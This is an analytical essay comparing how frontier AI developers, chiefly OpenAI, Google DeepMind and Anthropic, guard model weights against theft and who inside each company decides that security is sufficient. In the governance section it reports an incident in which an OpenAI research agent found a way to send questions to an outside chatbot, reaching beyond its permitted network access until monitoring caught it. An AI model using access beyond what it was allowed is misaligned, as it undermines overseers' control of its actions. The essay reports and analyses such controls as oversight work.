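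Encrypting checkpoints makes a stolen file useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls that computer may still be able to read them. RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses this risk with confidential computing. OpenAI has not said whether its new controls address it.

OpenAI has continued to tighten its rules since the launch. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed one review before it moved from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews give OpenAI more chances to consider theft, but most of the changes since the Hugging Face incident concern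 what a model might do rather than the theft of its weights.

### Google DeepMind's table of levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) pairs each of its thresholds, called critical capability levels, with a security level.

| Critical capability level | What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Level 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people helped most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
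| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Level 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | Level 2+ | The harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself |
| AI research acceleration 1 | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Level 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the weights are only part of what produces the speed-up |
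| AI research automation 1 | Can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

The numbers refer to RAND's levels. Level 2+ is Google's own addition, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* replaced a lower standard for misuse risks with it. Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response, and simulated attacks by testers who imitate an advanced hacking group.

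Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of controls. A Google model at Level 3 should be about as hard to steal as RAND's SL3 implies, but it need not have the two independent layers of security or the other SL3 measures. This is a fair use of the scale, given RAND's own caveats about its benchmarks, but it gives outsiders fewer specific controls to check.

This approach has an advantage over OpenAI's. Google's security rises with the danger, so readers can see that Google considers a model that automates AI research far more worth protecting than one that helps with cyberattacks. OpenAI applies one set of controls at High for all three abilities and has not yet published a higher set.

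Google's reasoning about biological weapons is less convincing. It argues that the amateurs whom such a model would help most are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3. That is true, but Google overlooks thieves who pass the weights on, as Anthropic does in its case for excluding insiders. Google seems to accept part of this, since it mentions leaks in the same table entry and designed Level 2+ partly to stop insiders and well-resourced groups. Those are roughly the attackers in OC3, so in practice Level 2+ may be closer to SL3 than its name suggests.

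The cyber entry in Google's table now looks dated. Google expected automated defence to limit the harm from a stolen model and judged that stronger security was probably not worth slowing innovation. It set no second, higher cyber level, so the recommendation would be Level 2+ even for a model with Astra's abilities. Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum, and it can adjust the recommendations as its understanding changes.

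### A recommendation with three ways to pass

The levels are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google has not promised to meet them before every launch. Under its rules, the security of a model at a critical level is acceptable if any one of these conditions holds:

1. The model's weights have protection at the recommended level.
2. Google otherwise judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models.
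3. Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Suppose Google trains a model that can automate the work of its research teams. The table recommends Level 4 security for such a model. If a rival with a similar model is at Level 2, Google could match that level and still call its own security adequate. The rival could use the same reasoning about Google. Both would then stay at Level 2, each citing the other's security, even though they agree that the right level is 4.

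Google's defence is that stronger security at one company does little good if a thief can get an equivalent model elsewhere. It says its recommendations will work only if the entire field applies them. This is a sound point about marginal risk, and it is strong when a rival has already published its weights, but weaker when the rival is merely careless. Thieves may not have stolen the rival's model yet, and a second poorly guarded model gives them another chance. OpenAI's similar clause is stricter because it requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the weaker company and to admit publicly that it has lowered its own.

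Google applies these conditions to further development as well as to deployment, so security can in principle delay training. Its safeguards against misuse matter only for external releases. But Google, like OpenAI, does its main capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, and may not know earlier that the model has reached a critical level. Google does use early-warning tests with a safety margin, and Google DeepMind (2025) said it also applies some security measures before a model reaches any threshold.

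Google's framework describes different evidence for product safeguards and for security. Before Google releases a model at a critical level, its staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, to support an assessment of the product's safeguards. For security, Google says only that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments, and that it keeps improving as a result. The framework does not require a written argument that a particular model's weights are safe from a particular attacker.

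The framework also doesn't commit Google to publishing the security level a model has reached. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, so the company did not have to show that it met a recommended security level for that launch.

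### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counted twelve developers with published policies. METR compiled it before Google and Anthropic revised their policies in 2026. Four of the other developers are large enough to matter here, and the text below describes the versions they published in 2025.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, classes models by risk. A model is high risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta will not release such a model and lets only a core research team use it, with protections against hacking and theft. A model is critical risk if it would uniquely enable such an attack. Meta then stops development and restricts access to a few experts. Its commitment to prevent hacking and theft is oddly weaker at this level, because it applies only as far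 as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Meta wrote these rules when it was publishing the weights of its Llama models, so security mattered mainly until release. Publishing the weights sets p to 1, so the risk assessment then depends entirely on R(stolen). OpenAI and Google also allow for the release of weights. OpenAI says that releasing weights may require a new assessment, and that testers should consider fine-tuning the model, as future users could.

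Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) comes closest to RAND's approach without adopting its security levels. It requires models with a high risk score to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. Microsoft said security practices for critical-risk models needed more work and would probably require tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth. The company will pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk.

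xAI, the developer of Grok, makes the boldest claim. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it said that its security was already sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That names an attacker but gives no idea of the attacker's size. A motivated student and a criminal syndicate with a million dollars are both non-state actors, and xAI offered no evidence that it could stop either.

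Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that exceeds a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards. It describes the extensive security practices of Amazon's cloud business but does not specify which class of attacker safeguards must withstand to count as "appropriate".

### The frameworks side by side

The table includes Anthropic's 2025 rule for comparison. "Consequence" means what the company has said it will do if security falls short.

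| Developer | Trigger for stronger security | Attacker named | Benchmark | Consequence if unmet | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | High ability in any tracked area, during development | "External and internal adversaries", no class given | Own list, aligned with general standards | No release until safeguards are sufficient | Short descriptions of controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Critical ability, during development | None | Not yet specified in the framework | Halt development | Astra's new controls and the resulting pauses, in outline |
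| Google | Critical capability level, for development and deployment | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups (Level 2+), and RAND's classes above that | RAND's goals, without its lists of controls | No further development or deployment, unless Google judges security adequate on other grounds | General description of testing |
| Anthropic (2025) | Company cannot rule out a capability threshold | Detailed list, with exclusions | Own four criteria | Interim measures, paused training or deleted weights | Report on more than 100 controls, without test results |
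| Meta (2025) | High or critical risk | None | None | Nothing specific to security, though the model stays unreleased | General description |
| Microsoft (2025) | High or critical risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Own examples of controls | Pause development and deployment | General description |
| xAI (2025) | None (a general claim) | "Motivated non-state actor" | None | None specific to security | The claim itself |
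| Amazon (2025) | Critical capability threshold | No class given | Own practices | No deployment | General description |

The consequences column makes the frameworks look stricter than they are. A company can enforce "no release without sufficient security" only if it can recognise insufficient security, and most of these companies have not said what would count as insufficient. Microsoft's short sentence about cybercrime groups and insiders may be more useful than OpenAI's two pages of practices, because a successful theft by either kind of attacker would be evidence that Microsoft's security fell short. OpenAI's list would be more useful for finding out what went wrong.

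### A model that could help novices make biological weapons

Suppose each company has trained a model that could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, and wants to sell access to the model through its product while keeping the weights private.

At OpenAI, the model reaches the High threshold for biology. The company must have the security practices on its list in place while it develops the model, and its safeguards against misuse in place before release. Astra's actual position is close to this. In OpenAI's tests, Astra passed three of the four marks that indicate High biological ability, once the company counted refusals as correct answers. Even before that adjustment, it scored about 56% on troubleshooting virology experiments, against a mark of 31%. It fell short of the fourth mark, which tested correcting published laboratory protocols.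 OpenAI still treated Astra as High to be cautious, and Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Opus 4.

Google would recommend Level 2+ if the model could add harm on a severe scale. If the harm would be significant but not severe, the model would reach only a lower "tracked" level, for which Google names no security level. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how many people an attack might kill, which is difficult to estimate.

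Anthropic's 2025 policy would require the ASL-3 Security Standard. Microsoft would probably score the model as high-risk and protect it against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Meta would withhold the model and limit access to a small team until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Amazon would need safeguards it considered appropriate. xAI's general claim about non-state thieves would also apply to this model.

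A criminal gang might bribe an engineer who has authorised access to the weights. Microsoft's promise covers this attack because it includes gangs and insiders. Google's Level 2+ is also meant to address it. OpenAI has to consider the engineer in its threat model, but its framework doesn't specify how likely its controls must be to stop the theft. Anthropic's standard leaves open whether it covers this attack, as it does for a bribed cloud technician. If the theft succeeded, xAI's claim, as worded, would clearly be false.

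If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, Google could accept weaker security on the grounds that a thief would gain little. OpenAI could also lower its safeguards after announcing the change publicly, if it judged the added risk small and stayed more protective than the other developer. That last condition would be easy to meet, since almost any security is more protective than publishing the weights.

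## Who decides that security is sufficient?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other official decide whether the company's security is good enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides, on the advice of a group of senior staff. The engineers who know the defences best supply much of the evidence but do not make the final decision. Most developers' policies promise some internal and external oversight, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the overseers' power varies a good deal.

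### Anthropic's Safeguards Report

Under the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) made "the ultimate determination" of whether security was sufficient. Staff first had to send them a Safeguards Report that documented the controls protecting the model's weights, argued that they met the ASL-3 Security Standard and recommended what to do about deployment. If the chief executive and RSO approved, they had to share their decision, the report and any comments with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward".

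The policy gave neither the Board nor the Trust a vote on the launch. A board can normally overrule its chief executive, but these directors would have had to do so after receiving the papers and before launch day, and the policy set no minimum time between the two.

Critics inside the company also had no guarantee of being heard before a decision. Anthropic promised to ask for comments from "internal teams with visibility into the relevant activities" and from outside experts, but mainly to improve its methods for the next assessment. The chief executive and RSO would "likely" seek comments before deciding, but only on "high-stakes issues". The policy didn't define that term, though the first launch under ASL-3 presumably qualified.

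According to Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Frontier Red Team tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) received both documents before the decision. The 2025 policy did not assign any team to criticise the security report.

The policy was also inconsistent about what a Safeguards Report had to show. Its procedure called for a record of how Anthropic had implemented the measures, but its glossary described a report on their "design and planned implementation". Under the glossary's wording, for example, a limit on outbound data could count in the company's favour even if engineers had only designed it and would not switch it on until after the launch.

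Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had several duties that could conflict. The RSO approved training and deployment decisions, checked contracts with deployment partners, made sure the policy had enough resources, interpreted its ambiguous passages and received reports that the company was breaking it. The RSO could also order a full capability assessment at any time, or restrict further training of a model just below a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as RSO. Kaplan's position as a co-founder made him harder to ignore, but he also had a large stake in the research that the policy might delay.

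### The Risk Report that replaced it

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the July version, in-house experts assess the risks of all covered models and draft a single Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and RSO receive the report and comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.

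This improves on the 2025 procedure because internal criticism now always reaches the two decision-makers before they decide. It is worse in that they no longer have to share their decision with the Board and the Trust before moving forward, only "promptly" after making it.

The decision has also changed. In 2025, the chief executive and RSO had to find that weight security met a particular standard. Security is now one part of a report that also covers product safeguards and the model's own behaviour, and explains whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The two officials could accept that a determined state could probably steal a model, and still approve the report because the model would add little to what that state can already do. This approach is reasonable, since the harm from a theft depends on the model. But nobody has to sign a separate finding that security is sufficient,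 so it is harder to hold anyone responsible if security proves inadequate.

The Board and the Trust have a veto only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, in which case both must approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other companies' models already pose it. This argument deserves extra scrutiny because a company under pressure to launch can nearly always find a rival that is behaving worse.

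However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a *major* role. Management drafts the report, so it could present the comparison with rivals as a supporting point and keep the decision to itself. The Trust has some means of noticing this. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

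Another gap is that a model launched between Risk Reports could reach customers with less internal review than the reports receive. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each launch. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the RSO must still approve the deployment. But the policy sets steps for internal criticism and for informing the Board only for Risk Reports, not for these shorter analyses.

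### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI separates the job of advising from the job of deciding. Its staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each with the controls meant to prevent it. The Preparedness Framework also requires the report to cover how well those controls work, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the evidence.

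The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It also considers which comparable models other developers have released and how well they protect them. This comparison is an ordinary part of the assessment at OpenAI, but at Anthropic a decision that relied heavily on it would go to the Board and the Trust.

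The final decision rests with "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster".

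SAG members serve one-year terms that the chief executive can decline to renew, so a member who keeps recommending delay has little protection. The group's influence comes mainly from the written record. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, so a chief executive who overrules the group leaves evidence for the Board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

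On paper, that power to reverse a decision is stronger than any Anthropic's policy gives its Board over an ordinary launch. But directors can reverse a questionable decision only if they know about it. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", which does not necessarily require management to report every launch on which the advisers and the chief executive disagreed.

In its November 2026 post, OpenAI described the safety reviews that a model must pass before staff use and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, states that the SAG may check the decisions at each stage and that the Board committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves open whether the SAG sees every move from one stage to the next.

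The first of these reviews comes when a model leaves research, but a thief could already have taken its weights by then. Until that review, protection depends on the rules for training and on whoever enforces them day to day.

Some decisions cannot wait for a committee. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The software now alerts security staff and stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reported. A similar delay could give a thief time to finish copying model weights, though this incident did not involve stolen weights.

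### Google DeepMind's councils

At Google, several committees share the judgment. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies would review and approve the company's response when a model reached an early-warning threshold. The framework named three such bodies as examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

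Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Senior people in the business were therefore judging its risks, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. Several councils may bring in more kinds of expertise, but the 2025 framework listed them with "such as" and "and/or", so a reader could not tell which one had to approve the security of a particular model's weights.

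### Four jobs inside one judgment

A finding that security is sufficient depends on four tasks: naming the attackers to defend against, building the controls, testing them, and accepting the remaining risk. The table shows who does each task at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to their published policies and announcements.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the attackers | In 2025, the policy itself listed them, and the chief executive and RSO proposed changes for the Board to approve. In 2026, the experts who draft the Risk Report describe the threats. | The SAG approves the scenarios for severe harm. The framework requires a separate analysis of likely intruders but names no unit to write it. |
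| Building controls | The security team, with other engineers | Security staff, though the framework assigns few controls to a named unit |
| Testing controls | In-house specialists, outside testers and auditors, with findings going to management | Its own teams and outside firms, with reports going to leadership |
| Accepting the remaining risk | The chief executive and RSO, plus the Board and Trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role | The chief executive or a designate, after advice from the SAG. The Board may reverse the decision. |

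The first job, setting the standard, gets the least attention, although it can decide the outcome. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and RSO would have proposed the change, and the Board would have approved it after consulting the Trust. Eight days later Anthropic launched Opus 4, which required the same two officials to find that the company met the narrowed standard. The Board's approval was some check on this, but a chief executive who can propose an easier standard and then judge whether the company meets it has more influence over the result than a list of approval steps suggests.

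At OpenAI, the people who study dangerous capabilities and those who study intruders seem to work separately. The company advertised in December 2025 for a Head of Preparedness to coordinate capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this post separately from the chief information security officer's, and lets the holder of either post propose changes to the framework. Someone still has to combine what the two groups know. Suppose the preparedness staff conclude that a model would be most dangerous in the hands of a small terrorist group, but the security staff have built their defences mainly against commercial spies. The company may then be unprepared for the most likely threat, even if each team has done its own work well. The Safeguards Report is the natural place to catch such a mismatch, because it must link each route to harm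 with a control.

Building controls is the most clearly technical of the four jobs. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, a firmer commitment than its 2025 statement that access "may require additional approvals".

Both companies bring in outsiders for testing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security "sprint" in which researchers from the firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences alongside its own teams. In December 2025, OpenAI had also planned to get outside advice from a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). The council could usefully question the company's assumptions about intruders, but it was to be advisory, with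 no announced role in approving launches.

What happens to the test results matters as much as who does the testing. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for sharing audit findings with "management", and OpenAI sends assessments of its controls to leadership. Besides the formal reports, the SAG considers "all other relevant materials", which could include the testers' own account. Neither company expressly requires that the risk unit see that account rather than the security team's summary of it. This matters because a summary such as "testers identified several issues, which we have addressed" can describe either a minor problem with laptops or a successful theft of the weights.

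### Should the security team be the judge?

The best argument for letting the security team decide is that it knows the company's security better than anyone else. Its engineers know which exceptions remain, which old server is still running because staff are afraid to switch it off, and which alerts people ignore at weekends. A chief executive who relies on a report knows only what the report contains. In the public dispute over Claude's cloud hosts, Jason Clinton, from Anthropic's security leadership, could make firm statements about the company's controls, while Holden Karnofsky could offer only an impression.

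The other argument for letting the security team judge its own work is that nobody outside the team would need a full account of the company's weaknesses. Such an account would help thieves, and every additional reader is another person they could bribe or hack.

However, the team would be judging its own work. An engineer who has spent a year building an access system may sincerely overestimate how well it works, and a security chief who admits that the defences are too weak may be admitting to a personal failure. But a security chief who wants a larger budget has a reason to call the defences inadequate. The team also needs the risk unit to tell it how much harm a thief could do, and neither group has special authority to decide who should bear the risk.

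A separate judge helps only if that person can look for problems independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the security team overlooks 30% of serious flaws and that a separate reviewer, examining the same systems, would overlook 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is

0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

A reviewer who only reads the team's report won't see any flaw the team overlooked, so the two together still miss 30% of flaws. The chief executive and RSO are closer to this reviewer's position unless they also have test results or comments from people who have examined the systems. Access to the testers therefore matters more than the reviewer's place on the organisation chart.

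A judge from outside the security team can also have a stake in the launch. The chief executive did not build the access controls, but probably wants the product out more than any engineer does. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The policy also bars outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The two people who make the final decision would almost certainly not meet those conditions.

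There are reasons to make executives responsible for the decision, but they do not show that executives should be able to approve a launch without anyone else's agreement. A chief executive can delay a launch, move engineers from other projects to security and answer to the Board for the result. An independent reviewer with no responsibility for the business might delay every launch without facing any personal consequences.

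The most sensible arrangement seems to be that the security team estimates what each class of attacker would need to do, testers report directly to the risk unit, and executives make the decision, which the Board can block. Both companies have parts of this arrangement. At each, the weakest part is the channel for reporting bad news about security to someone who doesn't want to launch.

### Comparison with the three lines model

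Banks and other large companies have long faced the same problem, and many use the three lines model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, so that managers cannot easily suppress its findings.

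For weight security, the engineers who build and run the controls belong in the first line. A security team that also writes the rules and checks whether researchers follow them is partly in the second. This mixture is common and often practical, but a company cannot then count its security team as an independent check on controls the team built. A risk unit fits the second line better, if it knows enough about security to challenge the engineers. OpenAI's SAG also belongs in the second line because it challenges and advises but does not decide.

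The third line is the hardest to find in the published arrangements. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy but does not say who conducts them or require the reviewers to report to the Board. It also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people received a Safeguards Report on time without checking whether the report was correct. OpenAI refers to ongoing legal and compliance reviews, which are usually second-line work in this model.

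In 2024, Anthropic planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes and periodically check whether they met the company's obligations. The council would have brought senior attention to security, but it would not have been a third line either, because executives would have sponsored it. An internal auditor with the right to inspect any system that holds weights and report directly to the Board would provide one at fairly low cost, but would need unusual technical skill.

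Banks with all three lines have still failed badly, sometimes because the second line lacked the standing to stop profitable business and sometimes because each line assumed that another had checked. A committee added to an AI company could fail for the same reasons.

### What an employee can do about a bad judgment

Employees are the people most likely to notice anything the formal reviews miss. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the RSO. This was awkward because an employee who thought Anthropic had launched a model without adequate security would have been complaining to one of the two people who had approved the launch. Reports about the RSO's own conduct could go to a member of the Board.

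The 2026 policy improves on this. Staff can now choose who receives a report, and at least one of the recipients must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. The Board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, whereas in 2025 the RSO updated directors on substantial cases and general trends. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help with security, because an engineer may see a worrying exception without knowing whether someone has approved it.

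The usefulness of a channel for reporting breaches depends on which rules the company can breach. In 2025, an engineer who believed that a criminal gang could steal the weights could allege that Anthropic was failing the ASL-3 Security Standard. Under the 2026 policy, the same engineer would do better to argue that the Risk Report described the controls wrongly. Anthropic has promised to follow that description or report significant departures from it, so a false or outdated description could be a breach. An engineer who thinks the description is accurate but the defences are too weak has a disagreement with management, which a compliance channel is not well suited to resolve.

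OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its Preparedness Framework or about how the company implements it. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. By November 2026, any employee could also propose that the company publish an account of a safety incident. If staff disagree about publication, the SAG decides.

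Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This protects an employee who writes that the company's security is inadequate, but it does not release them from a duty to keep the details confidential. Without those details, the public has little reason to believe the employee over the company.

In its first-year review of its own compliance, published in October 2024, Anthropic reported four shortfalls, all in capability testing. They included a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Security may have had no shortfalls, but a late test is also much easier for internal checks to spot than an access control that fails against a skilled intruder. Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

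### Who may read the full report

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the unredacted Risk Report with all regular-clearance staff. It now has to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, while regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grows.

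The security argument for the change is strong. If each reader independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% for 200 readers and 39% for 5,000.

Two hundred is also a large number of readers for a document that might describe a company's weakest points, and probably enough to include several people willing to object. But the minimum is fixed, so the share of staff who can check the full report may shrink as the company grows. Two hundred readers would be 10% of a company of 2,000 and 4% of a company of 5,000.

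The readers' knowledge matters more than their number. Suppose a redacted passage of the report says that every copy of the weights is on a monitored system, but one engineer alone knows of a copy that isn't. If that engineer is not among the 200 readers, no one who reads the passage will know to correct it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by including people who run the systems the report describes, but its policy does not specify how it chooses the readers.

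## Why did Anthropic turn state-level security from a requirement into a recommendation?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required security that could stop a state from stealing the weights of any model able to dramatically accelerate AI research. The policy now recommends that level of security to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops development by itself, careless ones may simply take the lead.

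### The standard Anthropic never wrote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a pledge not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, meant to protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers, at the higher of its two thresholds for AI research, where a model would roughly double the pace of progress.

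In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections 52 days later. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the commitment because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

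That is a fair point about tests, since a model may become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the security standard unspecified. Defences against states take years to build, and Anthropic could have adopted or amended the list of suitable controls that RAND published in 2024.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. It is therefore hard to say how much protection the company gave up in 2026. But Anthropic did drop a restriction in version 2.2, which barred it from launching a model that lacked the required standard unless it invoked its clause about reckless rivals.

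### What the company plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide recommendations refer to RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation to the industry |
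|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helps better-resourced teams make novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | Security research projects and close monitoring of AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against the most privileged insiders |

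The second row leaves a gap. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the teams it has in mind as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A state-backed team of this kind could be both the user Anthropic fears and a thief that ASL-3 security is not designed to stop.

In the third row, even the recommendation of "roughly SL4" may be too low. A state might well make stealing an automated AI researcher one of its highest priorities, and RAND assigns top-priority operations to SL5. Anthropic does say that security should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, which would mean more than SL4 if that attacker is a leading state making a maximum effort.

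By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. It kept both SL4 recommendations but changed the thresholds that trigger them. A model now reaches the threshold for novel weapons only if it can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. It reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling compounds. If computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, the year's gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and at double speed it is

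9 × 9 = 81.

Version 3.4 excludes the case where AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The exclusion makes less sense for weight security. Suppose progress without AI help falls to half its old rate, and a new model brings it back to the old rate. Overall progress looks normal, so this part of the threshold is not met, but a thief in the same position could double its rate of progress with a stolen copy.

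### The collective-action argument

Anthropic began by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

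Applied to weight security, the argument compares two risks. Suppose that a model calls for SL4 and Anthropic has only ASL-3 security. Let q be the chance that waiting for SL4 costs Anthropic its place at the frontier, and L the harm to the world if it does. Let Δp be the extra chance of theft if it goes ahead with the weaker security, and R the harm a thief could do with this model beyond what other available models already allow. Going ahead is the safer choice only if

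q × L > Δp × R.

As an illustration, if weaker security raises the chance of theft by 30 percentage points and R is half of L, q has to exceed 15%.

The argument therefore depends on three premises. Rivals must be unwilling to pause as well, because otherwise Anthropic would lose little by pausing. The wait must be long, which is plausible for SL4 but not for every improvement short of it. Anthropic must also be noticeably safer than whoever would replace it, because otherwise L is small. Outsiders have little evidence about whether its weight security is better, since companies keep most of the relevant facts confidential.

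The argument also depends on R being modest. R may be modest if several companies have similar models and similar security, because a thief could steal from another company instead. But R grows with Anthropic's lead, so the argument is weakest when Anthropic is furthest ahead.

Unlike most other safety failures, such as a user tricking Claude into answering a forbidden question, theft can also let other developers catch up with Anthropic. Anthropic worries about careless developers setting the pace, and a state that steals its best model can give it to them at once. If the world benefits from Anthropic's lead, weight security helps preserve that benefit and should be one of the last safeguards the company gives up for speed.

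Another reason for the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Any rule has this weakness if the company runs the test and bears the consequences of failing it. Version 3.0 also removed the lower research threshold, which Anthropic had found increasingly hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Removing it did not spare the company any security work, because the threshold required only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had.

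### Promises that depend on competitors

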